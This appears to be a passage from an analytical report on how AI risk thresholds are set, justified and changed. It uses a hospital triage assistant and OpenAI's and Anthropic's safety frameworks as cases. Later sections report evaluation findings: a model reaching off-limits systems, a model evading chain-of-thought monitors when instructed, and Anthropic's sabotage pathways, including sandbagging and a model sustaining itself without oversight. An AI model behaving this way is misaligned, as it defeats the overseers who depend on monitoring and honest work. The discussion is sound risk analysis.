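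OpenAI's standard of evidence also varies. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) describes how the company tightened its controls because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra was Critical. The August standard, being unable to rule it out, is safer for a developer to adopt in advance, because doubt is then a reason for more protection.

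For biology, OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds" on particular tests as stand-ins for the capability threshold. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the indicative threshold is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 56%. It passed the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level, so as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High.

On one of those three tests, the result depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra scored 63%, below the mark of 80%, but it scored 90% when refusals counted as successes. OpenAI also calculates this second score because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. The hospital faces a similar choice about how to count patients who leave a test conversation halfway, and it should decide before it sees the results.

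The consequences of a rating are the clearest part of the framework, but the same rating has different consequences in different areas. OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse before it releases a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity. Under the 2025 text, a High rating in self-improvement requires only stronger security controls. GPT-6.2 Astra received that rating in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

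For a Critical model, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company therefore writes the standard for ending its own halt. In August, it paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter controls and let other work continue. It then approved the release because it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to the critical commentary, this wording would fit any dangerous capability. The wording has the same flaw as the hospital's first draft, because it doesn't state an amount of risk.

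### Anthropic's thresholds for weapons and research

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop *new* weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

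Anthropic describes this team unusually precisely. It might have millions of dollars and members with recent PhDs from top international programmes, but without the model it would have to recruit one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. "Without the model" means, for example, with only the best AI models of 2023.

A fixed date like this is valuable because a developer that compared each model only with the one before could build a very dangerous model through many small improvements, without any single release crossing the threshold. The comparison should also be in absolute terms. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

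A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the rate of progress.

Doubling here means as much progress in one year as two years would normally bring. Anthropic's example starts from a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so "double the rate" means growth by a factor of about 81 in one year, not 18. In general, if normal progress multiplies the scale by *g* each year, doubled progress multiplies it by *g*². This is different from making researchers twice as productive, because doubling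 the work that goes into research does not necessarily double the progress.

Anthropic compares the new rate of AI progress with the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. These conditions are careful, but staff still have to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic also doesn't name a measure of overall capability for the comparison.

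OpenAI's Critical level requires work at five times the speed of 2024, so a model could cross Anthropic's threshold long before it crossed OpenAI's.

Next to the hospital's threshold, the gaps are easier to see:

| Threshold | Quantity | People | Period | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.5% | Patients with emergency symptoms | Every month | 95% confidence | No release |
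| OpenAI: biology, High | "Meaningful" help | Novice attackers | Open | Judgement, with marks on tests | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | "Many" systems | Open | Open | Judgement, with tests | Halt until OpenAI sets a standard |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | Five times the speed of 2024, or a superhuman researcher | Open | Several months, for the speed | Judgement, with tests | Halt until OpenAI sets a standard |
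| Anthropic: weapons | "Significantly" help, or replace scarce experts | Attackers, in detail | Open | Analysis and argument | Specified protections |
| Anthropic: automated research | Twice the normal rate, or all research staff replaced | Its own researchers | One year against two, for the rate | Observed or expected progress | Specified protections, and outside review of heavily redacted reports |

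None of the frontier thresholds specifies who is exposed to the risk, since a pandemic or a cyberattack could affect almost anyone. The weapons thresholds describe the attackers instead, which helps staff design tests.

The quantities are missing mainly because developers could not measure them. To show at 95% confidence that a model enables fewer than 0.01% of novices to make a weapon, a developer would need an experiment with about 30,000 novices in which none succeeded.

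An executive reading a memo needs to know that crossing one of Anthropic's thresholds does not automatically block a release. Anthropic lists the protections it plans to keep or add at each threshold, and it recommends that every developer at that point make a strong argument that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own, because it thinks that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones could set the pace of development.

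### Scale, catastrophe and unequal harm

A limit on the rate of harm gives each patient the same protection however many patients there are, but the total harm grows with use. If ten networks of the same size adopted the assistant, a 0.5% limit would allow 100 missed emergencies a month across them. A single faulty update could also affect all ten networks at once, causing about 660 missed emergencies in a day. Ten separate assistants would be unlikely to fail on the same day.

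Regulators in other industries often set one limit for the risk to an individual and another for single events that kill several people. A hospital could likewise combine its rate limit with a monthly total that would require a new decision. It should not shut the assistant down automatically at that total, because a larger service also sends more people to urgent care in time.

Some harms are too rare to measure by testing. Suppose an intruder changed the assistant's instructions so that it reassured everyone with chest pain. The network has never seen this happen, and no number of ordinary test messages would reveal how likely it is. The memo can instead set conditions that staff can check, such as that no one person can change the instructions alone and that the nurse on duty can switch the assistant off within ten minutes. If either condition fails, the network takes the assistant offline.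 Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers draw on similar principles of safe design, including separation of powers and systems that fail gracefully, when they set capability thresholds. An executive can verify such conditions but can't calculate the remaining risk from them, and the memo's writer should say so instead of inventing a probability.

An average can also hide harm to one group. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 emergency patients each month write in a language that the assistant handles badly. It misses eight of them (4%) and about two of the other 1,800 (0.1%). The overall miss rate is 0.49%, so the assistant still meets the threshold.

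The network could prevent this by applying the 0.5% limit separately to groups it names in advance. It could also set a stricter limit for the most vulnerable patients, as American rules for oil and gas facilities do for people in places like schools, hospitals and prisons. Separate limits require more test messages, because the team has to reach 95% confidence for each group. If the team can't collect enough messages in a particular language, it hasn't shown that the assistant is safe for patients who write in that language, and the network should keep sending their messages to a nurse.

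## How a threshold is justified, and when it may change

The network still has to explain why it chose 0.5%, since 0.1% or 2% would have been just as precise. Organisations usually defend a level of risk by comparing it with the risk of the practice the system replaces, borrowing it from another industry, weighing benefits against harms, or arguing that the release adds little to an existing danger.

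### Half as many misses as the nurses

At the moment, nurses answer the network's messages. They miss 1% of emergencies, which is 20 a month or 240 a year. If 1 miss in 20 causes serious harm, such as permanent damage to the heart, 12 patients a year suffer it. At a threshold of 0.5%, the assistant could miss 120 emergencies a year, which would mean 6 serious harms. The argument for the threshold is then:

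1. Missed emergencies already cause 12 serious harms a year.
2. An assistant that meets the threshold would cause at most 6, and no new harm large enough to cancel the difference.
3. The network may replace a practice with one that does the same job and harms fewer patients.
4. Therefore the network may release an assistant that meets the threshold.

The first premise depends on how well anyone has counted the nurses' misses. Suppose staff reviewed 1,000 past emergencies and found ten misses. The true miss rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and at the low end the threshold wouldn't improve on the nurses' rate. If staff reviewed a full year's 24,000 emergencies and found 240 misses, the range would shrink to roughly 0.9% to 1.1%.

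The second premise depends on the assistant's misses being as serious as the nurses', but they may be more serious. A tired nurse probably misses the subtle cases, whereas software might miss an obvious heart attack because the patient mentioned her symptoms after a question about her prescription. If 1 in 10 of the assistant's misses caused serious harm, 120 misses would lead to 12 serious harms, as many as now. Clinicians therefore need to look at which emergencies the assistant misses in testing, as well as how many.

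Even with good figures, a critic can reject the third premise. Nobody decided that missing 1% of emergencies was acceptable. That rate may result from two nurses covering a night shift meant for four, and half that rate may still be too high. The network also has other options, such as having nurses check the assistant's drafts. If they missed only 0.2% of emergencies, there would be between two and three serious harms a year instead of six.

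The network can reply that waiting also harms patients. Each month it keeps the present arrangement, nurses miss at least ten more patients than an assistant that meets the threshold would. This is a good reason to prefer the assistant to the present arrangement, but not to an alternative that the network could afford and hasn't tried. The comparison with nurses therefore sets a ceiling of 1%, because the network could hardly defend doing worse than its own nurses. Halving that to 0.5% leaves a margin for errors in the estimates, but whether 0.5% is low enough is a separate question.

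The team that built the assistant shouldn't decide how many missed strokes are acceptable in exchange for quicker replies, because it wants to launch. Clinicians can explain how bad a missed stroke is, but they have no special authority on that tradeoff. The patients who bear the risk should have a say. Ideally, the board sets the limit before anyone sees the test results, with advice from clinicians and patients' representatives. That way, the executive who signs the memo doesn't choose the limit herself with a launch date in mind.

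### Borrowing a limit

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, published its reasoning about such limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). For members of the public, it uses the same two figures as the nuclear industry, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. For workers, it sets the upper limit at 1 in 1,000. It calls the duty to keep reducing risks between the limits "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

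A hospital that borrows one of these limits assumes that society settled on it after long experience, that missed emergencies are a similar kind of risk, and that similar risks deserve similar limits. The second assumption is the weak one, as simple arithmetic with the hospital's figures shows.

Six serious harms in 2.4 million conversations a year is a risk of 1 in 400,000 per conversation. A patient who writes ten times a year would face a risk of 1 in 40,000, which falls in the HSE's middle band even if every serious harm were a death. But a patient who writes during an emergency faces a risk of 0.5% × 1/20, or 1 in 4,000, so one emergency a year would put her above the limit for the public. Whether the assistant passes therefore depends on whom the team counts as exposed. A team could also search through industries until it found a limit that its system met.

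Civil aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour is even harder to apply in other fields. AMC 25.1309, the European regulator's guidance on aircraft systems, explains how it was derived. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight-hours, and aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of them, or about one per 10 million flight-hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each. A hospital that adopted this limit would be relying on a guess about how many ways an aircraft can fail. The calculation also started from the industry's own accident record, so the limit is partly a comparison with existing practice.

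The network would do better to borrow ALARP's method. The comparison with nurses left open whether the network must keep reducing risk after it has met the threshold. Under ALARP, it must. Suppose a second filter would catch two more emergencies a month at a cost of $60,000 a year. It would prevent 24 misses a year and therefore 1.2 serious harms, or one for every $50,000. Few hospitals would call that grossly disproportionate, so the network should buy the filter even if the assistant already meets the 0.5% limit. If the filter cost $60 million a year, the network could reasonably refuse. Under this rule, 0.5% is the most harm the network will tolerate, and it aims for less.

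### Weighing benefits against harms

One way to justify a threshold is to weigh the benefits against the harms, since people tolerate a risk because they get something for it. On this view, an organisation may release a system if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms by more than those of any realistic alternative. The assistant would answer patients in minutes and free nurses for other work. If those gains outweigh six serious harms a year, and no realistic alternative does better, the network may accept 0.5%.

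This method lets the network find a problem that it would miss if it used the threshold alone. An assistant that sent everybody to urgent care would never miss an emergency, but it would also send 198,000 people a month who had no need to go, which would overwhelm the emergency department. The network has to count unnecessary referrals as a harm to see why such an assistant is a bad idea.

OpenAI made a trade-off of this kind with Astra. It warned users that the extra safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems, and it expected the checks to interfere more at launch than it ultimately wanted. Limiting the strongest cyber abilities to testers at first, and then to defenders, makes the trade-off easier to weigh, because these groups are the most likely to put those abilities to good use.

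If all benefits and harms are added together, small benefits to many people can outweigh a terrible harm to a few. If the assistant saved ten minutes in each of 2.4 million conversations a year, it would save 400,000 hours, or about 46 years. An analyst who valued a saved minute as much as a minute of extra life could conclude that this justifies someone's death, even though the person who dies gets none of the saved time.

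One answer is to set the ceiling first and weigh benefits only below it. The HSE rules out any activity above its upper limit, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. The hospital can do the same, with 0.5% as its ceiling. The difficulty remains for frontier developers, who have no ceiling expressed as an amount of harm and who estimate the benefits of products they are about to sell.

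### The argument from marginal risk

The argument from marginal risk is better than its critics sometimes allow:

1. People are harmed by the total danger from all the systems an attacker could use, whoever made them.
2. Rivals already offer systems with the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards.
3. If a careful developer withholds its model, attackers will use a rival's, so the total danger hardly falls.
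4. Withholding the model has costs. Users lose its benefits, and the developer loses money, staff and influence that it could have used to make the whole field safer.
5. Therefore the developer may release a model with a higher absolute risk than it would accept if it were alone in the market.

Comparing the assistant with nurses is different from comparing a new model with rivals' models. The network stops relying on nurses when it starts using the assistant, so the new harms replace the old ones. When a developer releases a model, its rivals' models stay on the market, so any new risk adds to the existing risk.

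Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

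These three conditions are real restrictions, but they do not apply when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient. The group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" among other factors, so OpenAI could give weight to a rival's carelessness in an ordinary review without announcing an adjustment.

The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it seems, because small increases compound. If five developers release models one after another and each raises the existing risk by 10%, each could plausibly call its own contribution modest, but together they would raise the risk by 61%. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but the least careful developer's safeguards still determine how far everyone else may lower theirs.

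Outsiders would also struggle to tell how much an adjustment had reduced the protection OpenAI requires, because the framework's sections on safeguards do not specify a level of assurance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this omission means the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Anthropic has relied on a version of the argument for longer, and has widened it over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces the change. Under the first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely. Under the second version, it could also do so if another developer had passed a threshold, or would soon pass it, without equivalent mitigations. Both clauses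 were exceptions to a policy under which Anthropic would otherwise pause.

In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped the implied commitment to pause and turned several of its strictest requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start with strong mitigations, which it could weaken if rivals did less, and now starts with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing protections.

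Anthropic gave three reasons. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, which made it hard to persuade others that a danger had arrived. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. And a single company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards at higher levels, such as a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had called "currently not possible".

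These reasons amount to a collective-action problem, in which each developer would prefer everyone to be careful but loses out if it is careful alone. Anthropic expects that it would also lose its ability to do safety research if it slowed down alone.

Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but they see serious drawbacks to dropping the commitment to pause. Without it, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would have shown the world that a leading developer was frightened, and Anthropic won't achieve the same effect by reporting that the risk is too high while defending the release. Other companies may weaken their own promises and cite Anthropic as their excuse. Williams and Freund also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic ought to campaign harder for regulation.

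They still prefer the new policy, on balance. Anthropic could have kept its promise and either fallen behind or used the exception. Using the exception would have given it an incentive to argue that the marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They think it is better for a company to be open about what it will do than to keep a commitment it won't follow. OpenAI's clause creates the same incentive, because OpenAI also judges for itself whether an adjustment increases the overall risk.

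The main problem with the marginal-risk argument is that every developer can use it at once. Each release strengthens it for the next developer, who can point to one more rival. Anthropic replies that one company cannot end a race by leaving it. That may well be right, and it is a reason to go ahead despite a high risk, but it doesn't make the risk acceptable. Marginal risk also can't support a stable threshold, because the permitted level would rise whenever a careless competitor released something worse. A memo should therefore not use marginal risk to set the limit.

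The argument is of little use to the hospital anyway, because a patient who writes to it about chest pain would otherwise have reached one of its nurses. The relevant comparison is therefore the nurses' 1% rate, not a public chatbot's record.

### The network's reasons for 0.5%

The network can now write down why it chose its level:

> A review of one year's records found that nurses miss 1% of emergencies, and the board set the limit at half that rate. The margin allows for errors in the 1% figure and for the chance that the assistant's misses will be more serious than the nurses'. Even below the limit, the team must adopt any further safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. The board will reconsider the limit if the 1% figure proves wrong, or if more than 1 in 20 of the assistant's misses cause serious harm.

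A reader who still thinks 0.5% is too high can see which premise she disagrees with. Anyone who later wants to change the figure will have to explain which of these reasons no longer holds.

### Correcting a measure or moving the limit

Thresholds sometimes have to change, because the first version may measure the wrong thing or circumstances may change. The danger is that people discover a threshold's flaws just when a system fails to meet it.

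Suppose clinicians realise that some test messages do not describe emergencies. The team should remove them, because an assistant that gave routine advice in those conversations made no mistake. The network still allows ten misses a month, so removing the messages corrects the measurement without changing the threshold. The clinicians should decide which messages to remove without seeing how the assistant answered them. Otherwise they may question the messages it failed on much more than the ones it passed.

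Suppose the assistant can't meet 0.5%, and an executive proposes 0.75% because that would still beat the nurses. The network would allow 15 misses a month instead of 10, and nine serious harms a year instead of six. The new limit might be defensible, but nobody has found a mistake in the old one.

A harder case arises if a better review finds that nurses actually miss 2% of emergencies. Setting the limit at half that rate would raise it to 1%, allowing 20 misses a month and 12 serious harms a year across the network, twice what the board had in mind. The team might call this an updated calculation, but whether it is one depends on whether the board approved a ratio or a number of injured patients. If the written reasons don't make this clear, only the board can answer. Here, too, the team should treat the change as a new limit.

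These cases suggest a test with two questions:

- How much harm did the old threshold allow, and how much would the new one allow?
- Would the system now waiting for release pass under each version?

A change to a threshold can count as a correction if the threshold would allow the same amount of harm or less. Staff can make the correction and record why, but if it would change the result for a system awaiting release from fail to pass, someone with no stake in the launch should approve it first. If the change would allow more harm, it is a new limit. Whoever set the old limit must decide whether to adopt the new one, which should apply only to later releases.

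The last rule will sometimes delay a system that should have been released, which is a serious drawback, particularly when the practice it would replace is harming people in the meantime. But without the rule, any team that failed a test could argue about the test instead of improving the system. If the delay would be dangerous, the executive can ask the board for an explicit exception.

A company that applies this test to itself may not convince anyone else. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments by releasing a coding model, and OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Outsiders can check such accusations more easily if the company has kept the old and new versions of a threshold and the results under each.

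### Anthropic's reworded thresholds

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026. The threshold had applied to a model that could "significantly help" a team develop such weapons, and now applies to one that could "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts the team would need. Anthropic said in its public list of changes that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern".

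There is a good case that this corrected a bad measure. A model that summarises papers and tidies up code helps almost any scientific team, and people can easily disagree about when that help becomes significant. "Functionally substitute" compares the model with the specialist whom the team in Anthropic's threat model lacks, which gives testers a more definite question: can the team do with the model what it could have done with the specialist?

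Anthropic had struggled with the ambiguity of its thresholds for some time. In February it wrote that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

However, replacing an expert is harder than helping one. A model that saved a weapons team six months of work might have crossed the old threshold without crossing the new one. The permitted risk therefore seems to have risen, unless Anthropic had always read "significantly help" to mean something close to replacement. A one-line explanation can't settle this. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that show the changed words, which is good practice. It could resolve the question by also publishing whether its models at the time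 crossed each version of the threshold.

An earlier change to Anthropic's threshold for AI research is easier to classify. Under the old policy, one threshold covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only the much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of progress into one.

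Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also dropped its promise to write an affirmative case explaining how it has reduced the risks from a model at the lower threshold. By the test above, Anthropic set a new limit, and it did so just as models were approaching the old one.

In Anthropic's favour, it called version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite rather than a technical correction. It had also promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its strongest new models without waiting for them to cross the threshold, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the announcement. Another argument for abandoning a threshold like this is that a company has a reason not to admit crossing it if that brings enormous costs or a pause. Williams and Freund report this as one of Anthropic's justifications for the rewrite. A threshold doesn't protect anyone if nobody dares to declare it crossed,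 though a company could also fix that by letting outsiders decide whether it has been crossed.

### Astra and the framework OpenAI is rewriting

OpenAI made such a declaration when it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. When it had earlier decided to slow the model's development, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

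OpenAI properly replaced one of its measures while gathering more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security holes into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed holes in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A lower score could have helped to clear Astra, but Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two holes that nobody had known about. These results strengthened the case for the Critical rating.

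OpenAI had not moved the threshold to avoid an unwelcome result, but its 2025 framework had not set a standard for releasing a Critical model. The company had to work out what would be sufficient while it was preparing the launch. Astra went on general release on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI first disclosed that it could not rule out a Critical rating. Because no earlier release standard existed, OpenAI cannot be accused of lowering one, but there is also none to check the release against.

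OpenAI strengthened its safeguards against two ways Astra could cause severe harm: attackers could misuse it, or the model could take harmful actions without authorisation. One evaluation of unauthorised actions gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach these off-limits systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

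Most of this evidence compares Astra with Sol, the model before it, so it has the same weakness as the hospital's comparison with nurses. Half as many failures could still cause more harm, because Astra can break into systems that Sol couldn't, and a single failure could do much more damage.

One safeguard also became less reliable. OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra controls this text better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI pointed out that these results come mostly from tests in which the model was instructed to hide, and that the company relies mainly on Astra's good behaviour, with monitoring as a second layer. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing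 the finding on launch day.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical level. It announced the rewrite only once it suspected that Astra was Critical, and then released Astra under the old text. OpenAI says it wants the new version to combine monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security across training and release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards as models grow more capable, and not simply as a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

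There is some doubt about who is responsible for this work at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI insists that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

On 18 November, OpenAI published a document on managing risk from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the document divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. This fills some of the gaps in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which concentrated on release and treated earlier stages more briefly. But OpenAI was still using the 2025 framework's levels that month, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement.

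Rewriting a framework can also remove a warning without loosening any limit. In 2025, OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels, which had no practical consequences for a release. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that these levels had helped people follow how dangerous models were becoming. The change was harmless by the test above, since OpenAI allowed no more risk than before. But he has a point, because with only two levels left, people get less warning that a model is approaching the lower one.

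OpenAI could make its next rewrite much easier to judge by rating Astra under both the old and new versions. If the new version rated Astra below the top level, readers would know to ask what had changed, since the model would be the same. They should also check whether the new version keeps the old rule on halting development of a Critical model. Weakening that rule would move a limit even if every definition of a dangerous capability stayed the same.

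## How residual risk is estimated and recorded

The network's team tests whether the assistant meets the 0.5% limit by assembling 1,500 test messages that describe emergency symptoms and running them through the assistant twice. On the first run, the language model works alone and fails to refer 12 of the patients to urgent care, or 0.8%. On the second run, a separate symptom screen also checks every message, and the model and the screen together miss 2, or 0.13%.

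### From test results to patients

At a rate of 0.13%, the assistant would miss about 2.7 of the network's 2,000 emergencies a month, or 32 a year. If 1 miss in 20 causes serious harm, the residual risk is about 1.6 patients seriously harmed a year. The inherent risk, without the screen, is 16 misses a month and nearly 10 serious harms a year, only slightly fewer than the nurses' 12.

With so few misses, an assistant with a higher true miss rate might have got the same result by luck, because it happened to get messages it could handle. The team therefore calculates an upper bound, the highest true miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

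If the true miss rate were 0.42%, the assistant would miss 6.3 of 1,500 messages on average. It would have a 0.2% chance of missing none, 1.2% of missing one and 3.6% of missing two, which adds up to 5%. At any higher rate, two or fewer misses would be even less likely. The upper bound is therefore 0.42%, which corresponds to 8.4 missed emergencies a month and about 5 serious harms a year.

The same calculation shows which results would have been good enough:

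| Misses in 1,500 | Observed rate | Upper bound | Meets the 0.5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.20% | Yes |
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.32% | Yes |
| 2 | 0.13% | 0.42% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.20% | 0.52% | No |
| 5 | 0.33% | 0.70% | No |
| 12 (the model alone) | 0.80% | 1.3% | No |

An assistant that missed five of the 1,500 messages would fail, even though its miss rate of 0.33% is below the 0.5% limit. An assistant that truly missed 0.5% of emergencies would miss five or fewer about a quarter of the time, so the result would be some evidence that the assistant meets the limit, but far from enough to show it at 95% confidence.

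If a test finds no misses, the team can estimate the 95% upper bound on the miss rate with the *rule of three*, which divides 3 by the number of messages tested. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* messages without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 1,500 messages, the upper bound is about 0.2%.

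The rule also gives the minimum useful test size. To show that the miss rate is 0.5% or less, the team needs to test about 600 emergencies without a miss. A hundred emergencies without a miss would show only that the rate is probably below 3%, which is six times the limit. If the network applies its limit separately to patients who write in a particular language, it also needs at least 600 test emergencies in that language.

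A small test can also fail a good assistant. If the true rate is 0.13%, the assistant still has about a one in three chance of failing by missing three or more of the 1,500 messages. With 3,000 messages, the team could allow eight misses, and the same assistant would pass about 98% of the time. The team should choose the larger test in advance, because it can't rerun a failed test with new messages until the assistant passes. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5% has a 2% chance of passing the 1,500-message test once, but nearly a 20% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts.

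The 0.42% upper bound accounts only for chance. It would be too low if the test messages were easier than real ones, as they may well be if clinicians wrote them. The estimate of 5 serious harms also assumes that "1 in 20" is exactly right; at 1 in 10, the estimate would be 10. The memo should call 0.42% a statistical bound and state that the estimate of 5 harms depends on both that bound and the assumed 1 in 20.

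### Why safeguards can't simply be multiplied

Teams often estimate the combined failure rate of several safeguards by multiplying their individual failure rates. If two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous messages, this gives an estimate that 1% get past both. The estimate is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. If both miss the same messages, the second adds nothing and 10% get through.

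The correct calculation multiplies the first layer's miss rate by the second layer's miss rate *on the messages the first one missed*. In the hospital's test, the model missed 12 messages and the screen caught 10 of them, so its miss rate on those messages was 2 in 12, or 17%.

Suppose the screen, tested alone on all 1,500 messages, missed 5%. A team that multiplied 0.8% by 5% would predict a combined rate of 0.04%, or 0.8 missed patients a month. The real figure is 2.7, more than three times as many. The screen does worse on the model's failures because some messages are hard for any reader. A patient who writes that he has "felt a bit off since lunch" may be having a heart attack, but his message gives both the model and the screen little evidence of it.

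Layers can also fail together because they share something, such as a server or an underlying model. If both layers pass their warnings to one nurse, neither works when she is off sick. The problem is worse when people try to misuse a system, because an attacker can keep looking for messages that get past every layer.

The best remedy is to test the whole system together, as the hospital did on its second run. If a team can't do that, it should at least test each later safeguard on cases that got past the earlier ones. Without either test, the only safe assumption is that the combined safeguards are no better than the best one alone.

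### Estimating a risk that nobody can count

Anthropic can't estimate the risk of an AI model causing a catastrophe from a large sample of cases, so in the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) it rated four kinds of risk in words. It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

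Anthropic described eight pathways for sabotage. For each, it estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be, then graded each reason for reassurance as strong, moderate or weak. In one pathway, "diffuse sandbagging", a model deliberately does poor work on safety research. Each act would be easy, but the model would have to do it very often. Anthropic's strong reason for reassurance was that its tests had found no goals that would lead the model to do this. It graded monitoring as a weak reason, because a model might do worse work without mentioning it in the reasoning that monitors read.

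These grades are more useful to an executive than the words "very low" because they show where the argument is weakest. In another pathway, a model keeps itself running inside the company without permission or oversight. Anthropic again graded monitoring as a weak reason for reassurance, and the model's apparent lack of any such inclination as a moderate one. It listed no other moderate or strong reason, although the model would have to do something difficult.

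In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company used something closer to a formula. It covered *misalignment*, which roughly means that a model's internal processing leads towards behaviour that an informed, reasonable person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. For each kind of misalignment:

> expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent

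Anthropic estimated the risk from three kinds of misalignment and added the results. The first is misalignment it already knows about. The second is unknown and *pervasive*, meaning it would affect the model's behaviour in many situations. The third is unknown and *context-dependent*, meaning it would appear only in circumstances unusual enough for testing to miss. Anthropic argued separately that its eight pathways were sufficient, and that the risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model was low.

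Critics can dispute one factor of the formula at a time. For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic claimed that it was "very unlikely" to exist and that the safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if it did. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputed the claim about safeguards. He argued that if misalignment affected a model's behaviour widely and nobody had noticed, the safeguards had probably missed it too. As with the hospital's symptom screen, the third factor has to describe how well the safeguards work in the cases that testing missed, where they may work much worse than usual.

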